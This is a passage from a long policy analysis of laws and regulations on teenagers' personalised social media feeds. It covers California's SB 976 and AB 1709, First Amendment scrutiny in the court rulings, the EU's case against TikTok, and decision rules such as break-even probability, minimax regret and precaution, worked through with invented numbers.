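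TikTok could measure exposure now without settling the argument about harm. It could report the share of users aged 13 to 17 for whom more than 30% of a week's videos are on one sensitive theme, both with dispersion and in a small holdout group without it. If the share were 0.5% with dispersion and 2% without, dispersion would keep 150,000 of 10 million teenagers out of such feeds and leave 50,000 in them. The Commission could ask for a stricter limit, and TikTok could show how many helpful videos that would hide. Both sides would then be arguing about a known number of teenagers, though they still would not know whether the 150,000 felt any better.

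The lack of a target is therefore a better defence against a fine for weak protections than against the finding that TikTok assessed the risk badly. A company can count repeated exposure without knowing what level is acceptable. The complaint about the missing target would be much stronger if TikTok had published both figures and the Commission had still called its measures ineffective without explaining what would be enough.

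## California's limits on personalised feeds and the constitutional test

The European Commission can act against TikTok over a merely foreseeable risk. An American state may have to prove much more, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and companies can ask a court to block a law on feeds before it takes effect. California has passed two such laws, and how much evidence of harm it needs to defend them depends largely on whether a ranked feed is the company's speech or a feature of its product.

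### What the two laws restrict

The first law, SB 976, dates from 2024 and restricts what it calls an "addictive feed". As Judge Edward Davila (2026) explains in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, the term covers any feed in which a service chooses or orders other users' posts based even partly on information the user has provided or other data linked to the user or their device, whether or not anyone is addicted to it.

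A company may not give a personalised feed to anyone it knows to be under 18 unless a parent has verifiably agreed. From 1 January 2027, the rule will cover anyone the company has not reasonably determined to be an adult. Companies must also let parents limit their child's time on a personalised feed, with a default of one hour a day.

The law still lets a company follow a user's explicit request to see, block or prioritise a particular creator's posts, answer a search, and use device settings or a signal that the user is a minor. The company may also use information that it doesn't keep linked to the user, as long as it ignores the user's earlier activity on the platform. The law doesn't cover the company's rules about which content to remove or demote.

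Governor Gavin Newsom signed the second law, AB 1709, on 10 September 2026. It applies to under-16s and takes effect in January 2027. A version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026) would have barred under-16s from having accounts on platforms with addictive feeds, much as Australia does. EPIC worked with lawmakers to change the bill so that young people would keep access to social media.

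The final text, as described in The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026), lets platforms keep accounts for under-16s if they leave out the features the law defines as addictive, including personalised feeds and autoplay. Otherwise they must delete the accounts and the associated personal information. Unlike SB 976, the law doesn't let parents give permission for the personalised feed.

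Both laws go further than the optional feed in Meta's settlement, because a teenager who does nothing gets a non-personalised feed.

### One teenager and five posts

Suppose a 15-year-old in California opens an app whose operator knows her age, and five posts are available. The last column assumes that courts will read AB 1709's definition of a personalised feed the same way as SB 976's.

| Post | Why the app would show it | SB 976, no parental permission | SB 976, with permission | AB 1709 |
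|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's photo | She follows the friend | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A chemistry video | She asked the app to put this channel first | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The day's most-watched clip | Millions of other people watched it | Probably allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed, without autoplay |
| A stranger's diet video | She lingered on similar videos | Not allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
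| A post from a diabetes support group | She watched a video about insulin pumps | Not allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |

The app may show the friend's photo in date order but may not move it up because she often comments on his pictures. If she searches for "type 1 diabetes", the app may show her the support group, but it may not save the search and use it to fill tomorrow's feed.

Neither law necessarily ends engagement-based ranking. Both restrict the use of information about this girl, but the app could still rank the most-watched clip first, because its popularity with other viewers is not information about her. In the formula from the first section, the app would have to replace its prediction for her with an average for all viewers. Suppose each second of watching is worth 0.01 points. If the app expects her to watch the diet video for 40 seconds, watch time adds 0.40 to its score.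 If the app has to use the average viewer's 12 seconds instead, watch time adds only 0.12. The diet video would lose its advantage with her, but a diet video that was popular with everyone could still come first.

When a teenager turns 16, AB 1709 stops applying and her parents can allow the personalised feed. At 18, she can have it without their permission.

### How much proof a state needs

An American court first asks whether a law restricts speech. If it doesn't, the state usually needs only a reasonable basis for passing it, and correlations between social media use and depression would easily provide one.

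If the law restricts speech regardless of its content, the court applies intermediate scrutiny. The state must show that the law serves an important interest and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. The legislature may draw reasonable conclusions from studies that experts dispute. A law that depends on the content of the speech normally faces strict scrutiny, under which the state must prove that the problem is real and that no less restrictive measure would solve it.

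In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to an earlier Californian law that banned the sale or rental of violent video games to under-18s. The state defended the law with psychologists' research linking such games to aggression. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, objected that nearly all of this research was correlational and that the effects were small. In one measure of aggression, children made louder noises for a few minutes after playing a violent game. One of the state's own experts had said the effects were about the same size as those of violence on television, which California had not restricted.

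California argued that a legislature may act on a reasonable prediction when the studies conflict. Scalia replied that this is true only under the more lenient test. Under strict scrutiny the state bears the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice". Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, cited experiments and longitudinal studies that supported the state, and thought judges should defer to an elected legislature on such a question.

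The research on feeds would probably not meet the evidence threshold set in *Brown*. The Melbourne study is correlational, and the large trials of quitting Facebook and Instagram studied adults and found only small effects. The platforms could also repeat the argument about television, since people who quit one app mostly moved to others.

Robert Shelby, a federal judge in Utah, reached a similar conclusion in *NetChoice v. Reyes* in 2024. Utah had required platforms to turn off autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications for minors. Shelby applied strict scrutiny, found that the state had not shown a causal link between social media and poor mental health, and blocked the law. He noted that the US Surgeon General's advisory on the subject, Utah's main evidence, was more cautious than the state's lawyers had suggested.

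### Different tests within one law

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, challenged SB 976 soon after it passed. Judge Ryan Nelson (2025) wrote the decision in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court treated two of the law's default settings very differently.

One setting hid the number of likes on posts in minors' feeds. Nelson reasoned that a platform could still show a minor the post but not one particular fact about it, so the rule depended on content and faced strict scrutiny. The rule failed that test because California could have encouraged platforms to offer voluntary filters, or taught parents and children how to use them. The court did not need to decide whether hiding likes helps anyone. Meta has since agreed in its settlement to hide like counts by default.

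The other setting makes minors' accounts private, so that only people connected to them can see their posts. This rule doesn't depend on what the posts say, so the court applied intermediate scrutiny. Nelson accepted that a private account "logically serves the end of protecting minors' mental health" by reducing screen time and the pursuit of approval from strangers. He cited no trial or survey for this. Instagram had tested hiding like counts from its users, so there was, if anything, more direct evidence about the like-count rule, which the court rejected.

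| SB 976 rule | Test the court applied | Position after the rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Parental permission for personalised feeds | None, because the court found no restriction of speech | In force, under appeal |
| Private accounts by default | Intermediate scrutiny | In force |
| Hidden like counts by default | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |
| Age checks from 2027 | None yet, because the state had not written the rules | Too early to challenge |

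Whether a law depends on content also affects what a legislature will try. A limit of two dieting videos in any twenty would target repeated exposure directly and take little away from most teenagers. But the statute would have to name dieting, so it would probably face strict scrutiny. A ban on using a teenager's history to choose any post, on any subject, would have a better chance in court, although it would take away much more. Ideally, a state would need the strongest evidence for the measures that restrict teenagers most, but the constitutional test can require stronger evidence for the less restrictive measure.

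### Is a ranked feed speech?

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited how platforms remove and demote posts. The majority said that a platform expresses itself when it applies its own content standards to its main feed. In a footnote, it left open whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to what users do online.

Nelson placed feeds on a spectrum between these two cases. An algorithm is more likely to be speech the more it carries out people's editorial directions, and it probably isn't speech if it just gives users what they appear to want. A feed's place on the spectrum depends on how it works, and NetChoice had supplied too little detail about its members' feeds. The court therefore left SB 976's feed limits in place and expected companies to bring their own cases.

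Google and Meta sued in November 2025, arguing that the law violates their right to choose and arrange other people's posts, and TikTok filed a similar suit, PPC Land reports. The case for treating their feeds as speech is serious. Employees decide what the recommender should aim for, and YouTube says it aims for long-term satisfaction, which is a judgment about what a good feed is. The companies say they can't separate recommending posts from enforcing their content standards, because both determine what a person sees. Newspaper editors also choose stories partly because they expect readers to like them, and they keep their constitutional protection even when they predict this accurately. In MLex's *Meta, TikTok push for injunction against California social-media addiction law* (2026), Meta and TikTok call control over personalised speech a historically unprecedented power for a state.

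California replies that the law doesn't require companies to carry or remove any message. Companies can still enforce all their content rules. Minors can still search for any post, follow anyone they like and, with a parent's permission, use the personalised feed. In the state's view, the companies have decided only to show people whatever will probably interest them, and the software selects posts without regard to their meaning. EPIC and a group of legal scholars support this argument, saying that such systems build profiles of users' behaviour instead of assessing the content of posts.

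On 5 August 2026, Davila refused to block California's feed limits. He called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". If an app shows someone a series of cat videos, he wrote, that isn't because its executives think cats are good. A rule against hate speech, by contrast, expresses a moral judgment that people have made and written down. He added that companies' rules may condemn posts encouraging self-harm while their recommenders promote the same posts.

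Davila did not need to weigh the evidence that the feeds harm anyone, because he had decided that they weren't speech. He mentioned the legislature's findings only as background, including that more than a third of teenagers say they use social media almost constantly. The findings also cite a report in which the US Surgeon General raised concerns about poor sleep, depression and self-harm among young users. Utah, which had also relied on a Surgeon General's advisory, lost under strict scrutiny.

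Davila's distinction fits some parts of a ranking formula better than others. A penalty on posts about extreme dieting expresses a judgment about content, and SB 976 does not restrict it, whereas the predicted probability that a girl will comment on a post is not a judgment of the post's quality. Since the formula adds these terms together, a company can remove one and keep the other. Other terms are harder to classify. Facebook's staff deliberately gave reshares a heavy weight, which changed what hundreds of millions of people saw, but it favoured a kind of behaviour rather than a message. Predicted answers to "was this worth your time?" are a mixture, because the company chooses the question but predicts the answers from users' data.

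The ruling is preliminary, and Davila acknowledged that further facts could change the result. The companies have appealed, but he declined to suspend the feed limits in the meantime, finding that they had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). If the Ninth Circuit decides that the feeds are speech, courts will have to decide which level of scrutiny applies. Nelson has already rejected the argument that SB 976 as a whole depends on content, so intermediate scrutiny looks more likely than the test in *Brown*. Under intermediate scrutiny, California would have to produce evidence but might not have to prove causation.

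### Teenagers' right to receive speech

In *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, Mackey (2026) argues for EFF that even if ranking isn't the company's speech, the posts in the feed are still speech that minors have a constitutional right to receive. He objects that teenagers need their parents' permission to see other people's recommended posts. EFF filed a brief in the appeal with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation.

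*Brown* supports this argument considerably. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that adults have no right to speak to children without going through their parents. Scalia replied that a law requiring parents' consent imposes the government's authority, subject only to a parental veto. As with the parental controls in Meta's settlement, the teenagers who most need to find people outside their homes may be the least able to ask permission.

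Davila answered that the law removes nothing from the platform, so minors can search for whatever they want. That is a good answer for someone who knows what she is looking for, but YouTube hosts about 20 billion videos, and a girl who has never heard of a diabetes support group can't search for it by name. In *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, Calvert (2026) similarly argues that the ruling damages both the platforms' rights and minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently.

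AB 1709 sharpens this disagreement because parents cannot opt out of it. Google and Meta challenged the law in the federal court for northern California on 4 November 2026, and TikTok sued in the central district the same day. According to Lecher (2026), in *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*, Google stresses parents' right to choose and says the law would "frustrate" YouTube's efforts to give under-16s a safe and enriching experience. Meta says it would make the state "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech". Calvert (2026), in *Banning Personalized Social Media Content Feeds for Minors Is Unproductive and Misguided*, was still urging the courts to block the law on 17 November.

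The companies also rely on Section 230, which protects them from liability for users' posts. They are therefore arguing that the posts are other people's speech and that the arrangement of those posts is their own. Both can be true, as with an anthology, but to support the second claim the companies must show that they do more than pass on what users seem to want.

Supporters of AB 1709 see it as a rule about product design. Common Sense Media's *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 1709* (2026) says it "goes after the design, not the speech", although the statement was about the earlier account ban. The description fits autoplay better than ranking, since a video's content is the same whether it starts automatically or the user taps to play it.

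### New York's version

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, uses almost the same definition of an addictive feed and also requires parental permission for under-18s. It bans notifications about such feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent agrees. The state attorney general's proposed rules of September 2025 would apply to services whose users spend at least 20% of their time on these feeds. Minors without permission could still see posts from accounts they follow, in a set order such as newest first. New York's law also forbids companies from giving teenagers a worse service because their parents refused permission, whereas AB 1709 lets a company delete a teenager's account if it doesn't want to build a non-personalised version. The Act takes effect 180 days after the rules become final. Its notification limits may be vulnerable because the U.S. District Court for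 the Northern District of California (2024) blocked similar limits in SB 976, though New York's courts don't have to follow that decision.

### Would removing personalisation help?

Nobody has shown that limiting personalised feeds would help teenagers. In trials, date-ordered feeds reduced the time adults spent on the apps, but none of the trials measured whether teenagers slept better, felt better or saw fewer posts about dieting. California's laws therefore rest on a plausible theory. If the main harm comes from recommenders showing a girl hundreds more diet videos because she lingered on a few, the laws remove the signal used to select them.

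They don't remove the accounts she already follows. If she follows five fitness influencers who each post four times a day, and her friends post a total of twenty times a day, half of her date-ordered feed will be about fitness. The company could cap those posts under its own content rules, but neither law requires it to.

The laws may also block some protections. A company could use a girl's history to see that she has watched forty diet videos this week and show her fewer. A literal reading of SB 976 could forbid this, because the company would be choosing posts based on her past behaviour without her having asked for the change. The company could probably defend this as content moderation, but no court has decided the question. A rule that treats all minors alike is legally safer, but it can't give extra protection to the few who need it most.

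The effect on time spent would depend on the app. If a teenager follows 50 accounts that each post every other day, a feed limited to those accounts gives her about 25 new posts a day and then runs out, which might help if she tends to scroll past midnight. TikTok relies more on videos from strangers, so its users may follow few accounts and find little to watch. The company says it would have to redesign what it offers younger users. It might fill the gap with videos that are popular with everyone, which would favour them over those from a chemistry channel or a support group.

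SB 976 required companies to report each year how many minors use their services and how many of those have a parent's permission for a personalised feed. The reports would have helped California learn how many families choose that feed. The district court blocked the requirement in 2024 as compelled speech, and the state did not appeal. The limits on personalised feeds remain enforceable for now.

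## Precaution and evidence thresholds compared

The judge who let California's feed limits stand and the judge who blocked Utah's law disagreed more about how much evidence a state needs than about the research itself. The other cases also differ in how much proof decision-makers required before acting.

### What each case required

| Case | Rule for acting | Burden of proof | How easily someone can reverse it |
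|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict | Evidence threshold of more than 50%, for one person | The plaintiff had to show that carelessness was a substantial factor in her harm | An appeal could overturn the award, which changes no feed |
| New Mexico's court order | Evidence threshold of more than 50%, for a public nuisance | The state had to show that Meta contributed to a continuing problem | A court can change the order |
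| Meta's settlement with the states | Precaution by agreement | None, because the two sides settled before a verdict | Hard for at least five years |
| TikTok's backtest | The company's own choice to protect 90% of users and measure the effect on use | None outside the company | Very easily, by changing the software |
| Australia's under-16 limit | Precaution by law | Platforms must take reasonable steps to keep children from holding accounts | Parliament could repeal it, but children may not recover lost contacts |
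| The EU's case against TikTok | Precaution against foreseeable risks | TikTok must assess and reduce risks, and the Commission must show that it did so badly | Fairly easily, because regulators can revise what they expect |
| California's feed limits | Precaution by law, perhaps with an evidence threshold in court | The state, if courts decide that feeds are speech | Parents can lift one law's limits for their child, but only a court or the legislature can lift the other's |

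Nobody in these cases set a scientific standard in advance, such as requiring two trials that each find a loss of more than 0.1 standard deviations. The courts came closest, because they applied a standard of proof that existed long before social media.

The amount of proof required also had little to do with how much the measure took away. Australia closed children's accounts on its legislature's judgment, while California's rule hiding like counts by default, which takes very little from teenagers, failed the strictest constitutional test. Legislators also answer to voters, who may want action before the research is settled. Hutchinson (2026), in *Building a framework to better protect teens on social media*, cites a Pew survey in which 56% of Americans supported a ban for under-16s. The poll gives some idea of whether people would rather risk an unnecessary restriction or a preventable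 harm, but it can't show whether feeds cause harm.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a platform is considering a cap on dieting videos in teenagers' feeds. The cap would lose an amount of value B, for instance by hiding recipes that people would have enjoyed. If long runs of dieting videos harm teenagers, the cap would prevent an amount of harm H, measured in the same units. If they don't, it would prevent none. Let p be the probability that such runs cause harm.

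On average, the cap averts p × H of harm and costs B, so its expected gain is p × H − B. Leaving the feed alone gains nothing. The cap is therefore worth imposing when p × H is greater than B, or

p > B/H

Requiring a particular level of certainty implies a judgment about how serious each of two mistakes would be. If the platform imposes the cap and the claim of harm is false, it loses B. If it does nothing and the claim is true, it misses a gain of H − B. The table shows what each threshold implies about these two mistakes.

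| Required probability | Harm averted, relative to cost | A needless cap, compared with a missed harm |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.05 times | 19 times as bad |
| 50% | 2 times | Equally bad |
| 5% | 20 times | One nineteenth as bad |

A 95% threshold would make sense for a measure that did almost as much damage as the harm it prevented, but it is hard to justify for a limit that does much less damage, such as one that hides a few recipes.

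### A worked example

Suppose B = 1, H = 8 and p = 0.3, all invented numbers. The break-even probability is B/H = 1/8, or 0.125. Because p is higher than that, the platform should impose the cap even though the causal claim is probably false.

| Choice | Gain if the claim is true (30%) | Gain if the claim is false (70%) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the feed alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impose the cap | 7 | −1 | 1.4 |
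| Learn the truth, then choose | 7 | 0 | 2.1 |

The last two rows differ by 0.7, which is the value of perfect information. This is the most the platform should pay for a study that would settle the question before its decision.

A platform does not need to delay the cap until that study is done. Suppose the figures apply to each year and the study takes one year. A platform that waits gains nothing in the first year and an average of 2.1 in each later year. One that imposes the cap during the study gains an average of 1.4 in the first year and the same 2.1 afterwards, provided it is free to remove the cap. Over five years, a cap that the platform can drop after the first year gains 9.8 on average, compared with 7 for one that it must keep throughout.

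People who disagree about the science may still agree on a policy. A sceptic who gives the claim a 15% chance of being true and a critic who gives it 80% should both accept this cap. If closing teenagers' accounts had a downside of 5 and averted the same harm of 8, the break-even probability would be 62.5%, and only the critic should support it.

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer. At p = 0.1, the cap loses 0.2 on average. The cap may also prevent less harm than the platform expects if teenagers watch the same videos elsewhere, as Meta warns in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026). If three quarters of the harm moves to another app, H falls to 2 and the break-even probability rises to 50%. A rule covering every large platform would restore most of the benefit.

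If the company adds 3 units of its own lost advertising revenue to B, the break-even probability again rises to 50%. A regulator could reasonably refuse to count money that the company earns by showing teenagers harmful videos.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 claims like this one are true, and that each claim is tested at the 5% significance level in a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The trials would correctly detect 240 effects and raise 35 false alarms (5% of 700), so a significant result would be right about 87% of the time, rather than the 95% that the significance level might suggest. Of the 725 claims without a significant result, 60, or 8%, would still be true. That is below the break-even of 12.5%, so the platform should remove the cap after a non-significant result. But if each trial had only a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, 18% of the claims without a significant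 result would be true, and the platform should keep the cap.

### How many teenagers should get the cap?

The calculation so far needs a value for p, and researchers may not be able to defend one. The economist Charles Manski has studied how to decide without one. One option is the minimax-regret rule, which picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret here means the loss compared with the best choice a decision-maker could have made knowing the truth.

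Let s be the share of teenagers who get the cap. If the causal claim is true, everyone without the cap misses a gain of 7, so the regret is 7 × (1 − s). If the claim is false, everyone with the cap loses 1, so the regret is s. Raising s reduces one regret and increases the other. The larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

7 × (1 − s) = s, so s = 7/8

The largest possible regret is then 0.875, compared with 1 if everyone gets the cap and 7 if nobody does. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, gives the general formula for the share of people who get a new policy. It is the policy's best-case gain divided by the gap between its best and worst cases, or 7/8 here.

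Manski would repeat the calculation as evidence arrives. His example is a summer programme that might help pupils complete more years of high school. With almost nothing known about its effects, the rule assigns it to 32.5% of pupils. As each year's results come in, the share rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%. Evidence that the cap could avert no more than 4 units of harm would reduce the share given the cap from seven eighths to three quarters. Evidence that it averts at least 1 unit would raise the share to 100%.

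For a large platform, the case for leaving out a full eighth of teenagers is weak. Doing so reduces the largest regret only from 1 to 0.875 and, if p is 0.3, gives up an eighth of the expected gain, or 0.175. The teenagers left out form a randomised comparison group, but a company with millions of users can learn a great deal from a much smaller one. TikTok's 90% rollout happens to match the share the rule gives when H is ten times B, but the company reportedly kept its large control group to measure use, not to limit regret.

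In *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (2008), Manski also acknowledges that the rule may not favour splitting a population if there are large fixed costs or moral duties that don't depend on consequences. One such duty might be to treat similar people alike. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025), he replies that a random draw gives everyone the same chance beforehand, though it treats them differently afterwards. Countries accept this for jury service and random tax audits, but parents may not accept it when a company leaves their child unprotected. Peer effects are another problem, since a girl with the cap will still see diet videos that her classmates share.

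Another rule, maximin, chooses the option with the best worst case, but its choice here depends on the baseline. If outcomes are measured against a harmless feed, the worst case is a loss of 8 without the cap and 1 with it, so maximin favours the cap. If they are measured against teenagers' well-being today, leaving the feed alone changes nothing, while the cap might cause a loss of 1, so maximin favours doing nothing. Minimax regret gives seven eighths with either baseline because it compares the two options under the same assumption about the facts.

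### When is a cap safer than a penalty weight?

A platform can apply the same reasoning to individual posts by changing the ranking formula:

adjusted score = score − λ × predicted harm

Here λ (lambda) is the penalty weight, and predicted harm is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a post promotes extreme dieting. Suppose showing a post that definitely promotes extreme dieting does harm worth 1 point of score if the causal claim is true. Since the claim has probability p, λ should equal p.

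In the earlier ranking example, the diet video scored 0.52, the quarrel 0.41 and the friend's photo 0.39. The classifier gave the diet video a probability, p, of 0.5. The table compares a penalty based on expected harm with one that starts only when p reaches 0.95.

| Probability that the claim is true | Diet video's score, expected-harm penalty | Diet video's score, 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|
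| 5% | 0.495 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 94% | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| 96% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With the expected-harm penalty, the video loses first place once p passes 22%. This follows from the break-even rule, since showing the quarrel instead lowers the engagement score by 0.11 points and averts 0.5 points of harm if the claim is true, and 0.11/0.5 is 22%. With the threshold, the video stays first until the evidence is nearly conclusive, then drops to last. Both methods have a weakness, because the score measures predicted engagement and so overstates what a girl who watches diet videos compulsively loses when she is shown something else.

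A cap suits harm that builds up with repeated exposure. Suppose each dieting video in a session is worth 0.6 units to the viewer. If the claim of harm is true, the first video does 0.4 units of harm, the second 0.8, the third 1.2, and so on. If the probability p that the claim is true is 0.3, the expected harm from the fifth video is 0.6 (0.3 × 5 × 0.4), which equals its value. The sixth does more expected harm than good, so the platform should stop at five. At p = 0.05 the cap would be 30 videos, and at p = 0.95 it would be one.

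A cap is also safer than a penalty for the people most at risk, because it applies however high a video scores. If a girl becomes preoccupied with her weight, her expected watch time for the diet video might rise from 40 seconds to 90. At 0.01 points a second, the extra 50 seconds raise its score to 1.02. The penalty of 0.15 lowers that to 0.87, which is still far above the other posts, but a cap of five would limit her exposure as before.

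Choosing between a penalty and a cap on recommended posts is similar to choosing between taxing pollution and limiting its quantity. Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a limit tends to be better when damage rises steeply with the quantity of pollution and the cost of reducing it is uncertain. Regulators can also check a cap by counting posts, whereas a company could cancel out a penalty by raising another weight in the recommender's objective.

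A penalty is better when each post is harmful on its own, or when posts within a category differ widely in value. It can leave an excellent cooking lesson near the top while lowering a video about fasting, whereas a cap might exclude the lesson because five worse videos came first. Platforms can use both, with a small penalty on every post and a cap as a backstop. They would need to apply the cap per day as well as per session, since a girl who opens the app ten times could otherwise see fifty dieting videos.

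### Protecting the teenagers at greatest risk

Adding up gains and losses can lead to a policy that leaves a few people badly off. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 teenagers are vulnerable to dieting videos and, if the causal claim is true, lose 0.6 SD of well-being each. Removing all such videos would lower every teenager's well-being by 0.01 SD, or 10 SD in total per 1,000 teenagers. If the causal claim has a probability of 0.3, removal would avert an expected 3.6 SD of harm (20 × 0.6 × 0.3), so by this method the platform should leave the videos in place.

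A cap could do much better because it affects only people who would otherwise exceed it. If there are 50 such people, including all 20 vulnerable teenagers, and the cap lowers each person's well-being by 0.02 SD, the total loss is 1 SD. If the cap averts half of the harm, the expected benefit is 1.8 SD, so it passes the test without giving anyone's well-being extra weight.

Some people would give the vulnerable extra weight anyway. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon, whose work on climate change appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, bases one argument for precaution on John Rawls's view that a fair society makes its worst-off group as well off as possible. If each gain or loss to the 20 vulnerable teenagers counts four times, removing all dieting videos also becomes worthwhile, with an expected net gain of 3.8, but the cap still does better, at 5.0.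 Choosing the multiplier is a moral judgment that no trial can settle, and a platform that uses one should publish it.

### The case for precaution and Sunstein's objection

People mean different things by precaution. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that when serious or irreversible damage threatens the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. Environmentalists, scientists and officials who met at Wingspread in 1998 went further. They said people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment before fully establishing cause and effect, and that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof. Under the Wingspread standard, TikTok would have to show that its recommender is safe enough for teenagers.

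Much of the support for precaution comes from past delays, as with asbestos, where proof of the link with lung disease often came too late to prevent severe damage (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Teenagers may also have moved to a new social media platform by the time researchers finish a long study of the old one, as Purtill (2023) explains in *Science doesn't yet support broad restrictions on teens' access to social media*. Welsey-Smith et al. argue that the harms look small but relatively consistent, and that the difficulty of proving causation shouldn't delay action when so many adolescents are exposed. They favour age checks and limits on harmful design features for people of all ages.

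The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that a strong precautionary principle can't guide anyone. He calls it "literally paralyzing" because both regulation and inaction create risks. In the feed example, the principle forbids leaving dieting videos uncapped, since they might worsen an eating disorder, but it also forbids the cap, which might hide the video that would have persuaded someone to seek treatment.

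Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle appeals to people because they notice risks that come easily to mind, neglect how unlikely some of them are, and overlook the side effects of regulation. His warning applies to social media. Chase Nasca's death is easy to picture, and his parents can sue TikTok. A teenager who felt less alone after seeing a stranger's post has no reason to go to court, so her experience is much less likely to become news.

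Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that Sunstein attacks an extreme version of it. Most versions apply only to serious threats, and the risks of acting and not acting are rarely equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel also proposes a consistency test, under which the principle must not recommend both for and against the same precaution. Among the precautions that pass, he would choose the least burdensome. A modest cap on dieting videos would probably pass, but closing teenagers' accounts might not, because losing online support could plausibly do some of them serious harm.

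Stephen Gardiner defends maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, but only when people can't reliably estimate probabilities, care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, would risk an unacceptable outcome by choosing otherwise, and face a realistic threat. The decision whether to recommend posts that encourage suicide comes close to meeting these conditions. The decision how much weight to give watch time fails the second, because teenagers get a good deal of value from videos chosen partly by how long they are likely to watch.

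The break-even rule avoids paralysis by counting the harms of both acting and not acting, and Sunstein accepts that even a low risk can justify precautions. His objection still matters when someone chooses the numbers. A regulator who includes eating disorders in H but omits lost support from B will find almost any restriction worth imposing.

Alan Randall adds that a precaution should require less evidence if it is likely to produce new evidence. By this standard, a cap that a platform introduces gradually and measures carefully is easier to justify than a national age limit with no comparison group. This also fits the National Academies committee's preference for safer design over broad bans. Sandro Galea, who worked on the committee's report, told Purtill that society lets people drive but requires training and safety features that improve as research does.

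### How much evidence is enough?

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgments, although they often say that they only establish the facts and leave such judgments to others. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this depends on "how serious a mistake would be". For example, we would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

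Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000) shows in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* how this risk affects the choice of a significance level. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but causes researchers to miss more real effects. They can reduce both errors only with a better study, such as a larger one.

In the 2020 election trial, the Instagram result was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. That correction makes sense for a journal that wants to avoid publishing chance findings. For a platform considering a protection with few downsides, missing a real effect is the worse error, so it could reasonably give the uncorrected estimate more weight. Manski makes the related objection that hypothesis tests limit how often people make the wrong choice but don't account for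 how much damage it does.

One reply to Rudner is that scientists need only report probabilities and let others decide what to do. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. His answer is only partly convincing, because a researcher who publishes an estimate with its confidence interval leaves much more of the decision to a regulator than one who announces that social media is or isn't harmful.

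Douglas's argument is harder to avoid, because researchers also take inductive risks before they have a result. Someone studying rabbit holes has to decide whether a "what I eat in a day" video counts as dieting content. The study may exaggerate the problem if the definition is too broad or hide it if the definition is too narrow, and a regulator who sees only the final percentage can't recalculate it under a different definition. Researchers could help by publishing results under both a broad and a narrow definition.

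A standard set in advance is harder to manipulate than the break-even formula, in which officials who already want a restriction can choose a high value of p to justify it and companies can choose a low one. People have often been confident that new entertainment was corrupting the young, as California's legislators were about violent video games. A regulator using the formula could keep much of the advantage of a preset standard by publishing its estimates of B and H before a study begins and stating which results would make it add or remove the cap.

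### Thresholds can reward companies for not looking

Companies hold most of the data on their feeds, so the burden of proof affects what anyone learns about them. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that companies that must show an activity is safe have a reason to study it. If the activity is presumed safe until someone proves otherwise, companies may prefer not to find out whether it is.

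Suppose a cap would cost a company $10 million in revenue, and a conclusive study has a 30% chance of showing that teenagers need it. If the cap applies only once someone proves harm, the company loses nothing without the study and an average of $3 million with it. If the cap applies until the company shows that it is unnecessary, the company loses $10 million without the study and an average of $3 million with it. The second rule gives the company a reason to run a study that it would avoid under the first, because the study saves it an average of $7 million.

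Meta had little financial incentive to replace Project Mercury with a better trial, whatever its reason for ending the project. The lawsuits that drew on the company's internal research have probably reduced that incentive further.

Reversing the burden of proof gives companies an incentive to run trials too small to detect anything and present the lack of a significant effect as proof of safety. A regulator can prevent this by requiring the company to rule out a harm of a stated size, such as a loss of more than 0.05 standard deviations. It shouldn't demand proof of absolute safety, which nobody could provide for a feed, a school or a football team.

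Arcuri also suggests sharing the burden of proof. People who want regulation would present some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and the company would then have to provide information about its product. The EU's Digital Services Act works somewhat like this, although TikTok's risk report contained few measurements.

### What precaution can cost isolated teenagers

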